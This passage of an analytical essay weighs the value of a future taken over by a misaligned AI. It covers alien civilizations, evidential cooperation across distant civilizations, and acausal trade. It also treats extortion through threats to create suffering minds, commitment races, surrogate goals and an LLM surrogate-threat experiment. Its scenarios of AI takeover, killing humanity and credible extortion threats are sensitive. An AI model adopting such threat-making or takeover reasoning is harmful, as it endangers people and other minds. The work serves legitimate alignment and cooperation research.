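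Greenblatt estimates that AI control would achieve a ninth of the value he could achieve himself, which allows a test of his ranking. If aliens would claim 64% of the space, the AI is worse than no civilization from Earth as long as they would achieve more than 17% of the value he could achieve with the same space. If they would claim 84%, they would need to achieve 13%. If they would claim only 15%, they would need to achieve 74%, which is a lot to expect. The estimate of a ninth leaves out trade, and Greenblatt thinks that trade without contact might supply about half the value of AI control. Including it would double all three thresholds. The last would rise to 148%, so in that case the AI would almost certainly be better than no civilization from Earth.

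A ninth is far too high for an AI that doesn't care about welfare at all. If the minds it creates as byproducts suffer, the result is worse than an empty universe even if no aliens would have claimed the space, and worse still if the AI displaces aliens who care about welfare. If those minds are happy and score +0.01 overall, the result is better than an empty universe. But if alien space averages 0.17, as in the earlier example, the AI is worse than no civilization from Earth whenever aliens would have claimed more than 6% of its territory. Greenblatt's ranking therefore holds up better for a completely indifferent AI than for the mixture of AIs he had in mind.

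If humans died out without building a superintelligence, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which would remain habitable for complex life for about another billion years. An expanding AI would prevent that too, so it may also be wrong to compare a future controlled by AI with one that has no civilization from Earth.

The ranking reverses if the aliens would do more harm than good. If others would have claimed 64% of the space, an AI whose workers suffered would still reduce total harm as long as the aliens' use of each star system would have been more than about 1.6 times as bad as the AI's. Soares considers bad alien futures fairly rare, but someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could conclude that many civilizations he would call good do more harm than good.

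All of these comparisons assume that the AI expands. An indifferent AI with a modest goal might kill everyone on Earth and never leave the solar system. It would then produce few byproducts, and any alien civilization that eventually arrived would find nearly every other star unused.

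## Cooperation with civilizations that can never be contacted

Alien neighbors could offer an AI something in exchange for allowing happy minds in its territory, but they might not arrive for hundreds of millions of years, or at all. If the universe is large enough, far more civilizations are too distant ever to exchange signals with the AI. A paperclip maximizer might still help some of them through evidential cooperation, in which an agent promotes the values of distant agents who reason similarly because its choice to help is evidence that they help in return. Unlike a deal to spare Earth, this could involve a large part of the AI's territory, perhaps whole galaxies filled with happy minds that the AI doesn't care about.

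### Twenty identical letters

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C earns each of the other nineteen players $2, while answering D earns the player $5. Everyone gets $38 if all twenty answer C, but only $5 if all twenty answer D. Yet whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C.

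The letter adds that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about strange problems like this one. A player who settles on C therefore has reason to expect more Cs from the others, even though no answer influences any other. If a player's choice of C raises by d the probability that each of the others answers C, it adds 19 × $2 × d to the player's expected payoff. This increase is more than $5 when d is above about 13 percentage points.

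Whether a player should count that money depends on which theory of rational choice is right. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends D. Evidential decision theory favors the action that would be the best news about the world, so it recommends C if the players are similar enough.

Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many civilizations that can never interact. Some agents in it will think about such problems in similar ways but want different things. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and has nearly eliminated it where it lives. It could remove a little more, worth 1 unit to it, or create a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. One of those agents may live in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve.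 If the first agent guesses what the second would want and does it where it lives, that is evidence that agents like the second, who reason in the same way, do the same for agents like the first.

These civilizations send each other nothing, and they don't test each other as Matolcsi's humans would test an AI. An evidential cooperator gains nothing by cheating, because its decision to fake its help would be evidence that the others are faking theirs. It also makes sense for the cooperator to help agents who can't repay it, because that decision is evidence that other agents will help those who can't repay them.

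### A galaxy for a galaxy

The agent that wanted less suffering had almost run out of good uses for its resources. A paperclip maximizer never does, so it needs some other reason to give up a galaxy. Suppose it holds region A, a civilization that maximizes welfare holds region B, and the two regions suit different purposes:

| Region | Who holds it | Welfare per galaxy | Paperclips per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
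| A | Paperclip maximizer | 2 | 1 |
| B | Welfare maximizer | 1 | 2 |

Each galaxy can serve only one of the two goals. If each agent pursues its own goal, the AI gets 1 unit of paperclips per galaxy and the welfare maximizer gets 1 unit of welfare per galaxy. If each serves the other's goal, both get 2 units per galaxy. The AI's region, A, then fills with happy minds, and the welfare maximizer's region, B, fills with paperclips.

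For each pair of galaxies, total welfare rises from 1 to 2, because A gains 2 units and B loses 1. If humanity had kept control of A and maximized welfare there, the total would have been 3. In this example, cooperation recovers half of the welfare lost to the takeover.

More generally, suppose the AI gives up a fraction s of A and the welfare maximizer gives up a fraction t of B. Both gain if

paperclip yield of A ÷ paperclip yield of B < t ÷ s < welfare yield of A ÷ welfare yield of B.

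In the example, the limits are 1/2 and 2, so a one-for-one exchange works. If A were ten times as productive as B for both purposes, both limits would be 10 and no exchange could benefit both sides. Oesterheld illustrates equal yields with a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal leaves one less for their own, so cooperation gains them nothing. If production is more efficient at larger volumes, dividing the steel between the two products would leave both rulers worse off.

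The steel example assumes that a piece of steel can't serve both monarchs. With a hybrid good, such as paperclips made by happy miners, both sides can gain even when the regions are identical. Suppose every galaxy can produce 1 unit of paperclips, 1 unit of welfare, or 0.9 units of each. If each side has one galaxy and produces only what it values, each gets 1. If both choose the mixture, each gets 0.9 from its own galaxy and 0.9 from the other's, or 1.8 in total.

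### Why a distant galaxy might be worth more

As far as astronomers can tell, the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so galaxies beyond the horizon probably contain much the same mixture of hydrogen, iron and starlight as nearby ones. Two maximizers in the same universe may therefore have almost equal yields. Yields could differ more if there are other universes with other laws, since one might be good for running minds but have hardly any metal.

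Agents could also value identical galaxies differently. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a 2024 collection of answers to objections, describes a problem for anyone who cares about an infinite universe. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, their total gain is infinite, and by ordinary arithmetic it would be no larger if each gained $2. An agent could avoid this result by giving some parts of the universe more weight than others. A paperclip maximizer and a welfare maximizer might choose different weights.

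Suppose every galaxy yields 1 unit of either good, but the AI counts what happens in B double and the welfare maximizer counts what happens in A double. The gains are then the same as in the table. If each counts its own region double instead, both already control what they value most, so neither will trade. Humans tend to favor what is near them. Oesterheld observes that people usually prefer to give to local causes, even though their money would do more good in poor countries. A paperclip maximizer might have no such bias, but a strong bias in the welfare maximizer would still prevent a trade.

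### Whether the AI would accept the reasoning

An AI that follows causal decision theory will keep region A for itself. The theory has a lot of academic support, but *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* collects cases in which following it seems to be a mistake. In one, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent chooses between two bets on a proposition it can't influence. The first pays 10 if the proposition is true and loses 1 if it is false. The second pays 1 if the proposition is true and loses 10 if false. The first is better by 9 either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. But anyone who takes the first bet should be nearly certain that the proposition is false, and anyone who takes the second should be nearly certain that it is true. People who follow the theory therefore expect to lose 1, while people who take the second bet expect to win 1. A paperclip maximizer would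 have a motive to abandon a theory that kept losing it paperclips, although philosophers still dispute such cases.

In a companion note, *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld finds it plausible that AIs will take correlation into account. He notes that others can read and copy an AI's source code, so such reasoning may matter more to AIs than to other agents. This gives less reassurance about a paperclip maximizer that mostly meets its own copies. They all want paperclips, so they would cooperate under either causal or non-causal decision theory, and the AI couldn't learn from their success which theory was right.

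An AI that is unsure which decision theory is correct might hedge between them. Suppose it gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being correct. If that theory is correct, giving up one galaxy's worth of paperclips would be evidence that distant agents will make a million galaxies' worth. Weighted by the 1%, the gain is 10,000 galaxies' worth, so the AI should cooperate. This assumes that an agent should weigh theories of rational choice by their probability, as it weighs ordinary possibilities, and an AI might not accept that.

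The AI also has to care about places it can never reach. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds) calls the necessary values "universe-wide". An agent with such values would care mainly about its impact on distant regions if that impact were large enough. Finnveden warns that misaligned AIs may not have universe-wide values by default, and may not accept the reasoning even if they do. An AI that wanted only a high number in its own reward register might seize galaxies to protect the register, but nobody in another universe could give it anything it wanted.

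Cooperation could also fail if the AI learned too much. Under evidential decision theory, a choice can be evidence only about things the agent doesn't already know. A superintelligence that had worked out exactly what distant civilizations do would have no further reason to help them. Oesterheld answers that a rational AI would commit to cooperation before finding out.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory and rewrites how it makes decisions. He argues that the new version will try to help the agents that the old version correlated with, not those that resemble only the new version. How a mature AI uses its galaxies could therefore depend on which distant agents it resembled when it was much younger.

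### Similar minds with different goals

Even an AI that accepts the reasoning needs enough correlation with the agents it would help. For two agents in the same position, Oesterheld derives the condition

benefit to the other > own loss ÷ (P(C|C) − P(C|D)),

where P(C|C) is the chance that the other agent cooperates if the first does, and P(C|D) is the chance that it cooperates if the first doesn't. If each is 80% likely to do what the other does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the loss. In the example with two regions, the benefit is twice the loss, so each side must be more than 75% likely to match the other.

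Few civilizations will resemble an AI that closely, but weak correlations can add up. Suppose 99.99% of agents decide independently of the AI, and its cooperation makes each of the others only one percentage point more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of those others, the AI should expect ten million more of them to cooperate. A few agents might tend to do the opposite of the AI, but this can't be the general pattern, because if one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, the first and third always agree.

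Large numbers don't settle the question, because the AI's choice is also evidence about other paperclip maximizers. If it gives up galaxies, they are more likely to do so too, and it loses the paperclips they would have made. Say that its choice raises the probability of the same choice by a for each paperclip maximizer and by b for each welfare maximizer. If the two kinds are equally common and hold regions like A and B, the AI loses 1 × a for each paperclip maximizer and gains 2 × b for each welfare maximizer. Cooperation is worthwhile if

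b ÷ a > 1/2.

The AI needs to know how much less its choice reveals about agents with different goals than about agents that share its own. This ratio would be the same if all the correlations were a thousand times weaker.

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, uses a similar ratio to estimate how much a civilization should value a benefit to a random other civilization, compared with an equal benefit to itself:

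f + (1 − f) × b ÷ a,

where f is how much the civilization's values overlap with those of others on average. For humanity, he guesses an overlap of about 18% and a ratio of one third. That gives about 45%, or 2.5 times the value that the overlap alone would give. He calls his inputs terrible and suspects that more thought would give a multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10. The estimate also leaves out misaligned AIs. A paperclip maximizer's goal has almost no overlap with welfare, so its reason to help would come almost entirely from the ratio. With a ratio of one third, it would keep its galaxies if yields differed by 2 to 1, as in the example, and share them only if they differed by more than 3 to 1.

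In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans, early AIs or, probably, advanced superintelligences. If b ÷ a were one hundredth, the yields would have to differ by more than 100 to 1.

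Oesterheld expects some agents to reason similarly despite having very different goals, because a decision theory is about how to achieve goals, whatever they are. In his example, twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture have the same reason to cooperate as players who want money. Finnveden thinks the case for correlation is weaker between humans and misaligned AIs than between two evolved species, since their minds and situations differ more. But a welfare maximizer that controls galaxies would probably also be a superintelligence, so it might resemble the paperclip maximizer more than either resembles a human.

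*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives another reason for optimism. Every agent can ask whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone it cooperates with, and that question may look much the same whatever the agent wants and wherever it lives. One commenter remained unconvinced by this claim, and thought that how common evidential cooperation is depends heavily on it. A very abstract commitment is easier to share, but each agent still has to turn it into a decision about particular galaxies.

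### Guessing what strangers want

An AI that cooperated would have to decide whose goals to serve, and many of those goals could have nothing to do with welfare. Oesterheld suggests that all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of their values. If those values are linear and each galaxy can serve only one goal, each galaxy goes to the goal whose weight multiplied by its yield in that galaxy is highest. The AI's territory could fill with happy minds or with gold obelisks that another cooperator values.

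The weight given to welfare is more likely to affect how the AI's workers feel. In the earlier example of an alien buyer, making the unhappy workers happy used a billionth of the AI's resources and improved the balance by 0.02. An AI that maximized the weighted sum would make that change if an ordinary good life counted for more than one twenty-millionth as much as the paperclips from the same resources.

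Distant agents may also agree more about suffering than about what makes a good life. Finnveden gives an example in which ten times as many agents share a person's idea of suffering as share the person's idea of a good future. The decisions of the larger group correlate half as strongly with the person's on average, so cooperation would make reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to creating that future. An AI in a similar position might help more by sparing its workers pain than by making optimized minds.

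The AI would have to work out these preferences without hearing from anyone. Oesterheld proposes studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. A superintelligence that simulated evolution to learn more might cause the suffering that many of its partners would want it to prevent. How accurate it needs to be depends on how values vary between civilizations. If each civilization has complex values far from everyone else's, an AI that gets them slightly wrong may help nobody, but if their values cover a continuous range, an AI that misjudges one civilization's values will still help another.

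Some agents can't be helped, such as Oesterheld's imagined Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and can't exist under our universe's physics. The welfare maximizer might also find paperclip maximizers hard to help, since AIs could want almost anything. As with Matolcsi's tests, it could solve this by supporting a representative sample of AI goals, if it could estimate which goals were common.

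The cooperators also need to choose compatible plans. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and like the two flavors in different proportions. Many exchanges would leave all three better off, but the players have to send their cake without discussing which exchange to make. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats the general problem as bargaining between agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that divides the gains fairly, which requires estimating how much influence the other agents think they have. A superintelligence might find such a policy, but it would gain only if enough distant agents found a similar one.

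### Greenblatt's half and Dai's reply

Greenblatt guessed that trade without contact might supply about half the value of AI control, and he attributed the other half to what the AI itself valued. His guess covers acausal trade in general, including deals that depend on prediction. He also guessed that the gains from trade might be worth 10% of the value of our universe, though he called himself "wildly uncertain". These guesses fit his estimate of a ninth for AI control without trade, because a tenth and a ninth are each about half of their sum.

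A completely indifferent AI would lose the half that came from its own values but could keep the half from trade. In the running example, 10% of the best possible future is worth 100 per unit of computation, or 10,000 times the byproduct suffering. Even if the chance of the AI trading on this scale were only one in a thousand, trade would on average add ten times as much value as the byproducts took away, though it would add nothing in the other 999 futures.

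Dai replied that a misaligned AI's influence on other civilizations could do more harm than its trade did good. Most of the good or harm done by a civilization from Earth may come from this influence, because our universe may be very small compared with everything that exists. He expected an aligned civilization to influence others for the better and a misaligned AI to influence them for the worse. For example, a misaligned AI might compete with kinder civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. That harm could far outweigh the value of any happy minds it made at home. Dai's best guess was that control by a misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because he gave some weight to views that focus on suffering.

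Greenblatt answered that the small size of our universe should reduce both effects equally. An AI that controls a trillionth of everything that exists has little effect at home, but it also has little to offer anyone else. Its influence elsewhere would matter much more if distant civilizations gave our universe far more weight than the AI did, as in the exchange between regions A and B. Greenblatt thought such differences were reasonably likely to make trade the source of most value or disvalue. He and Dai therefore disagreed mainly about whether the influence would be good or bad, with Dai less optimistic about races to make binding commitments first. If Dai is right, an AI could fill its own galaxies with happy minds and still make things worse overall.

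## Threats, conflict and suffering made on purpose

Leaving aside the near misses in training, a paperclip maximizer has no reason of its own to design minds that suffer as much as possible. But other agents might make large concessions to prevent this, so the AI could threaten to create such minds.

### A galaxy held hostage

Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a civilization that maximizes welfare each control many galaxies. The AI demands four of the civilization's galaxies and threatens to fill one of its own with the worst suffering it can design if it doesn't get them. To make the threat believable, it makes itself unable to change its mind.

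In the running example, a galaxy of optimized happy minds scores 1,000 per unit of computation. In his 2024 exchange with Dai, Greenblatt guessed that the worst use of computation might be five times as bad as the best use is good, so the galaxy of suffering would score −5,000. The civilization would lose 4,000 by complying and 5,000 by refusing. If it compares only those two losses, it will comply, and it would give up anything up to five galaxies.

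If the civilization refuses, the AI loses one galaxy's worth of paperclips. Let q be the chance that the civilization pays. The threat is worth making if

4q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/5.

The threatened harm has to be extreme for the threat to work. Byproduct minds score only −1, so the civilization would give up at most a thousandth of a galaxy to prevent a whole galaxy of them, and the AI would need to be about 99.9% sure of success. Threatening to withhold something good is also weaker because, as MacAskill notes, a threatener can usually get more leverage from the same resources by causing a specific harm. A threatener therefore wants as much suffering per unit of computation as possible.

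If the civilization gives in, nobody suffers, but the AI turns four more galaxies into paperclips and the happy minds that would have lived there never exist. The AI causes suffering only if the threat fails, and doing so uses up a galaxy it could have turned into paperclips. It would therefore carry out the threat only if it had committed itself in advance or wanted later targets to take it seriously. Suffering on this scale would usually result from a mistake, either because the AI overestimated the chance that the civilization would give in or because the civilization wrongly thought the AI was bluffing.

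### Only those who care are worth threatening

An AI can gain from threatening to cause suffering only if its target cares about suffering and has something the AI wants. A second paperclip maximizer wouldn't give anything up to prevent suffering. It would respond to threats against its paperclips, but destroying paperclips doesn't cause suffering.

That description fits the humane rivals, alien neighbors and distant civilizations that might add happy minds to the AI's future. If successful humans would give an AI ten planets for sparing one Earth, an AI might also threaten the people on Earth to get planets. Survivors with a single star would have little to extort, but they could become hostages in a dispute with someone richer.

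In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought concludes that threats could make some futures where humanity survives worse than extinction. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

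Courts punish extortion today, but MacAskill doubts that groups with very different values would agree on a stable legal system that prevented all such threats. The law forbids Bob to demand money from Alice with a threat of violence, for example, but not to tell her that he will be sad without the money, even if his sadness distresses her. The evidence is thin. Forethought hasn't studied threats in depth, and it says people are reluctant to publish research on them because learning about threats can make them more likely.

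### Committing before the other side does

The civilization could protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, as long as the AI learned of this before making its own commitment. If the AI commits first, the civilization may do better to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

A game from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, shows the danger. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or give way and only defend its own territory. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

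| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland gives way | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Aliceland visibly commits to its demand, Bobbesia can only choose between −3 and 0, so it gives way and Aliceland gets 2. Bobbesia could have gotten the 2 by committing first. If each commits before learning that the other has, they fight a devastating war.

In a commitment race, being first depends more on what each side knows than on when it acts. An agent that studies the others before committing may discover commitments that leave it with only bad options, so it has a reason to commit while it is still ignorant. Agents that never meet can have the same problem if they predict one another's choices. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution.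 The other judges fairness by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other side had made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other side could exploit this by demanding more, so both sides might prefer unconditional promises. Two AIs could then each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource.

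People rarely fight this way, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might, because an AI can bind itself by rewriting its code, which people can't do. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make herself do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. Still, police and reputations are part of why people rarely threaten each other, and civilizations in different galaxies may have neither.

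### Refusing to pay, and deciding later

If every AI knew that the civilization would never give in, q would be zero and threatening it would only waste resources. But a policy of refusing protects the civilization only from AIs that know about the policy and believe it. If an AI commits to a threat too early, or expects the civilization to weaken, the civilization will refuse and the AI will create the suffering.

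Baumann adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a commitment to refuse makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents that adopt one to discourage others from doing the same. The policy also requires the civilization to recognize threats, which can be hard. Suppose an alien offers to use anesthesia in its experiments for a price. The offer is a trade if the alien would have run the experiments anyway, but a threat if it planned them only to get paid.

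Greenblatt suggested that an agent could avoid rushing into commitments by committing now to one rule. Once it understands what a reasonable process for making commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that process all along. If the reasonable policy was to refuse threats, an AI would gain nothing by threatening the agent before the agent had worked this out. Greenblatt thought the rule would probably work, though he said this wasn't obvious. It seems a good defence against an AI that can predict where the agent's reasoning will lead, but it helps less against one that has already made a crude commitment of its own. Two agents that adopt the rule could also disagree about what is reasonable, like the AIs in Kokotajlo's example.

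### A harmless thing to threaten

Another remedy is meant to make threats harmless when they fail and are carried out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the next year. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she cares more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless piece of metal rather than killing her.

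The civilization in the earlier example could build an AI to negotiate for it, and make that AI as averse to wasted galaxies as to galaxies of suffering. The paperclip maximizer could then threaten to leave one of its galaxies unused. The maximizer would lose the same number of paperclips if the threat failed, and the negotiator would be just as likely to give in, but a failed threat would now score 0 instead of −5,000.

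This remedy works especially well with an indifferent AI. A paperclip maximizer should switch to the harmless threat if carrying it out would take slightly fewer resources, whereas a sadistic AI would insist on real suffering. The remedy prevents the suffering but not the extortion, because the maximizer would still collect four galaxies whenever the negotiator gave in.

The paperclip maximizer also has to believe that the negotiator has the new goal. Once the negotiator has the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret, so announcing the change beforehand is easier. The harmless threat also has to remain about as attractive as the original one when circumstances change. If platinum became scarce, Bob might go back to threatening murder. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann treats private information as a key obstacle, since each side may not know exactly how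 attractive each threat is to the other.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on several older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each of its 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertising, with a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. The aim was for the model to give in equally often to both. Simply explaining this aim to the model worked badly. Using three separate prompts worked much better. The model first detected a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary one, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original. Additional training worked about as well but had more side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to threats, the trained models' choices shifted by about 9%, compared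 with 1–5% for the three prompts.

The models could only give in or refuse. The experiment didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and target it instead, which is probably the harder part.

### War without the armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalize the idea to conflicts in which both sides make demands. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia let representatives decide whether to demand the desert. Their parliaments first agree to send only unarmed leaders, and tell the representatives to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, nobody fights, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

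In one equilibrium of the original game, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country's average payoff is 0.75, and the agreement raises it to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the agreement replaces the worst outcome and leaves the others unchanged. The agreement is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no side worse off however the representatives would have played.

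A paperclip maximizer and a humane civilization could make a similar agreement. For example, they could bargain as usual but settle any war by simulating it and accepting the result, provided that nobody in the simulation could feel. Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use such agreements by default, but sees several ways they could fail. If conflict becomes less harmful, each side may demand more, as insured drivers may take more risks. The two sides might insist on different agreements. Early decisions could rule out an agreement. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a war between AIs could kill everyone able to approve the change.

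DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study how much these agreements can reduce losses from failed coordination. The Center on Long-Term Risk says they found conditions under which every agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the agents must be able to check how the others would have responded to different commitments, which would be hard for civilizations that can't exchange signals.

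In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards, including promises to disarm. Between galaxies, a promise never to build minds in order to make them suffer would be as hard to enforce as a promise to treat workers well.

### How little it would take

MacAskill calculates how much value carried-out threats would remove from an otherwise excellent future. If they used 1% of all resources, and good and bad had equal weight, the future would lose only 2% of its value. If the bad weighed 100 times as much as the good, the future would have negative value overall. With Greenblatt's factor of five, the future would lose 6% of its value.

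An indifferent AI's future may have no such value to lose. In the running example, its byproduct minds score −0.01 in total, and 1% of resources spent on the worst suffering would score −50. The share at which designed suffering equals the byproducts is

0.01 ÷ 5,000 = 1 in 500,000.

Above that share, the dilution argument works again, but with the opposite sign from the hopeful cases.

Greenblatt thought it unlikely that threateners would extort more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much people care about them. That figure measures what threateners receive, so estimating the suffering takes further assumptions. Suppose that every threat is like the one against the civilization, and that targets give in 99% of the time. A hundred threats would then gain the threateners 396 galaxies and fill one galaxy with suffering. If the galaxies gained made up 5% of all resources, about 0.013%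 of resources would go to suffering, for a score of −0.63, which is 63 times the byproduct suffering. The two would be equal if only about one threat in 6,000 failed.

Greenblatt expected more good from trade than harm from threats, because carrying out a threat is wasteful. In the example, his guess of a 10% gain from trade is worth +100, and spending 2% of all resources on the worst suffering would cancel it. His argument is a good reason to expect that few threats would be carried out, but even a few could outweigh the byproducts.

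Dai was less optimistic about commitment races and thought the worst outcomes might be much further from zero than the best. These were two of his reasons for guessing that a universe under misaligned AI has negative expected value. If the worst use of computation were 100 times as bad as the best is good, a tenth of one percent of resources spent that way would cancel the same gain from trade. The two men's guesses are close enough that modest changes to the inputs could reverse the sign of the expected value. Someone who counts only suffering would ignore the +100. For that person, contact with caring agents would improve the AI's future only if those agents prevented more suffering among the AI's workers than failed threats created.
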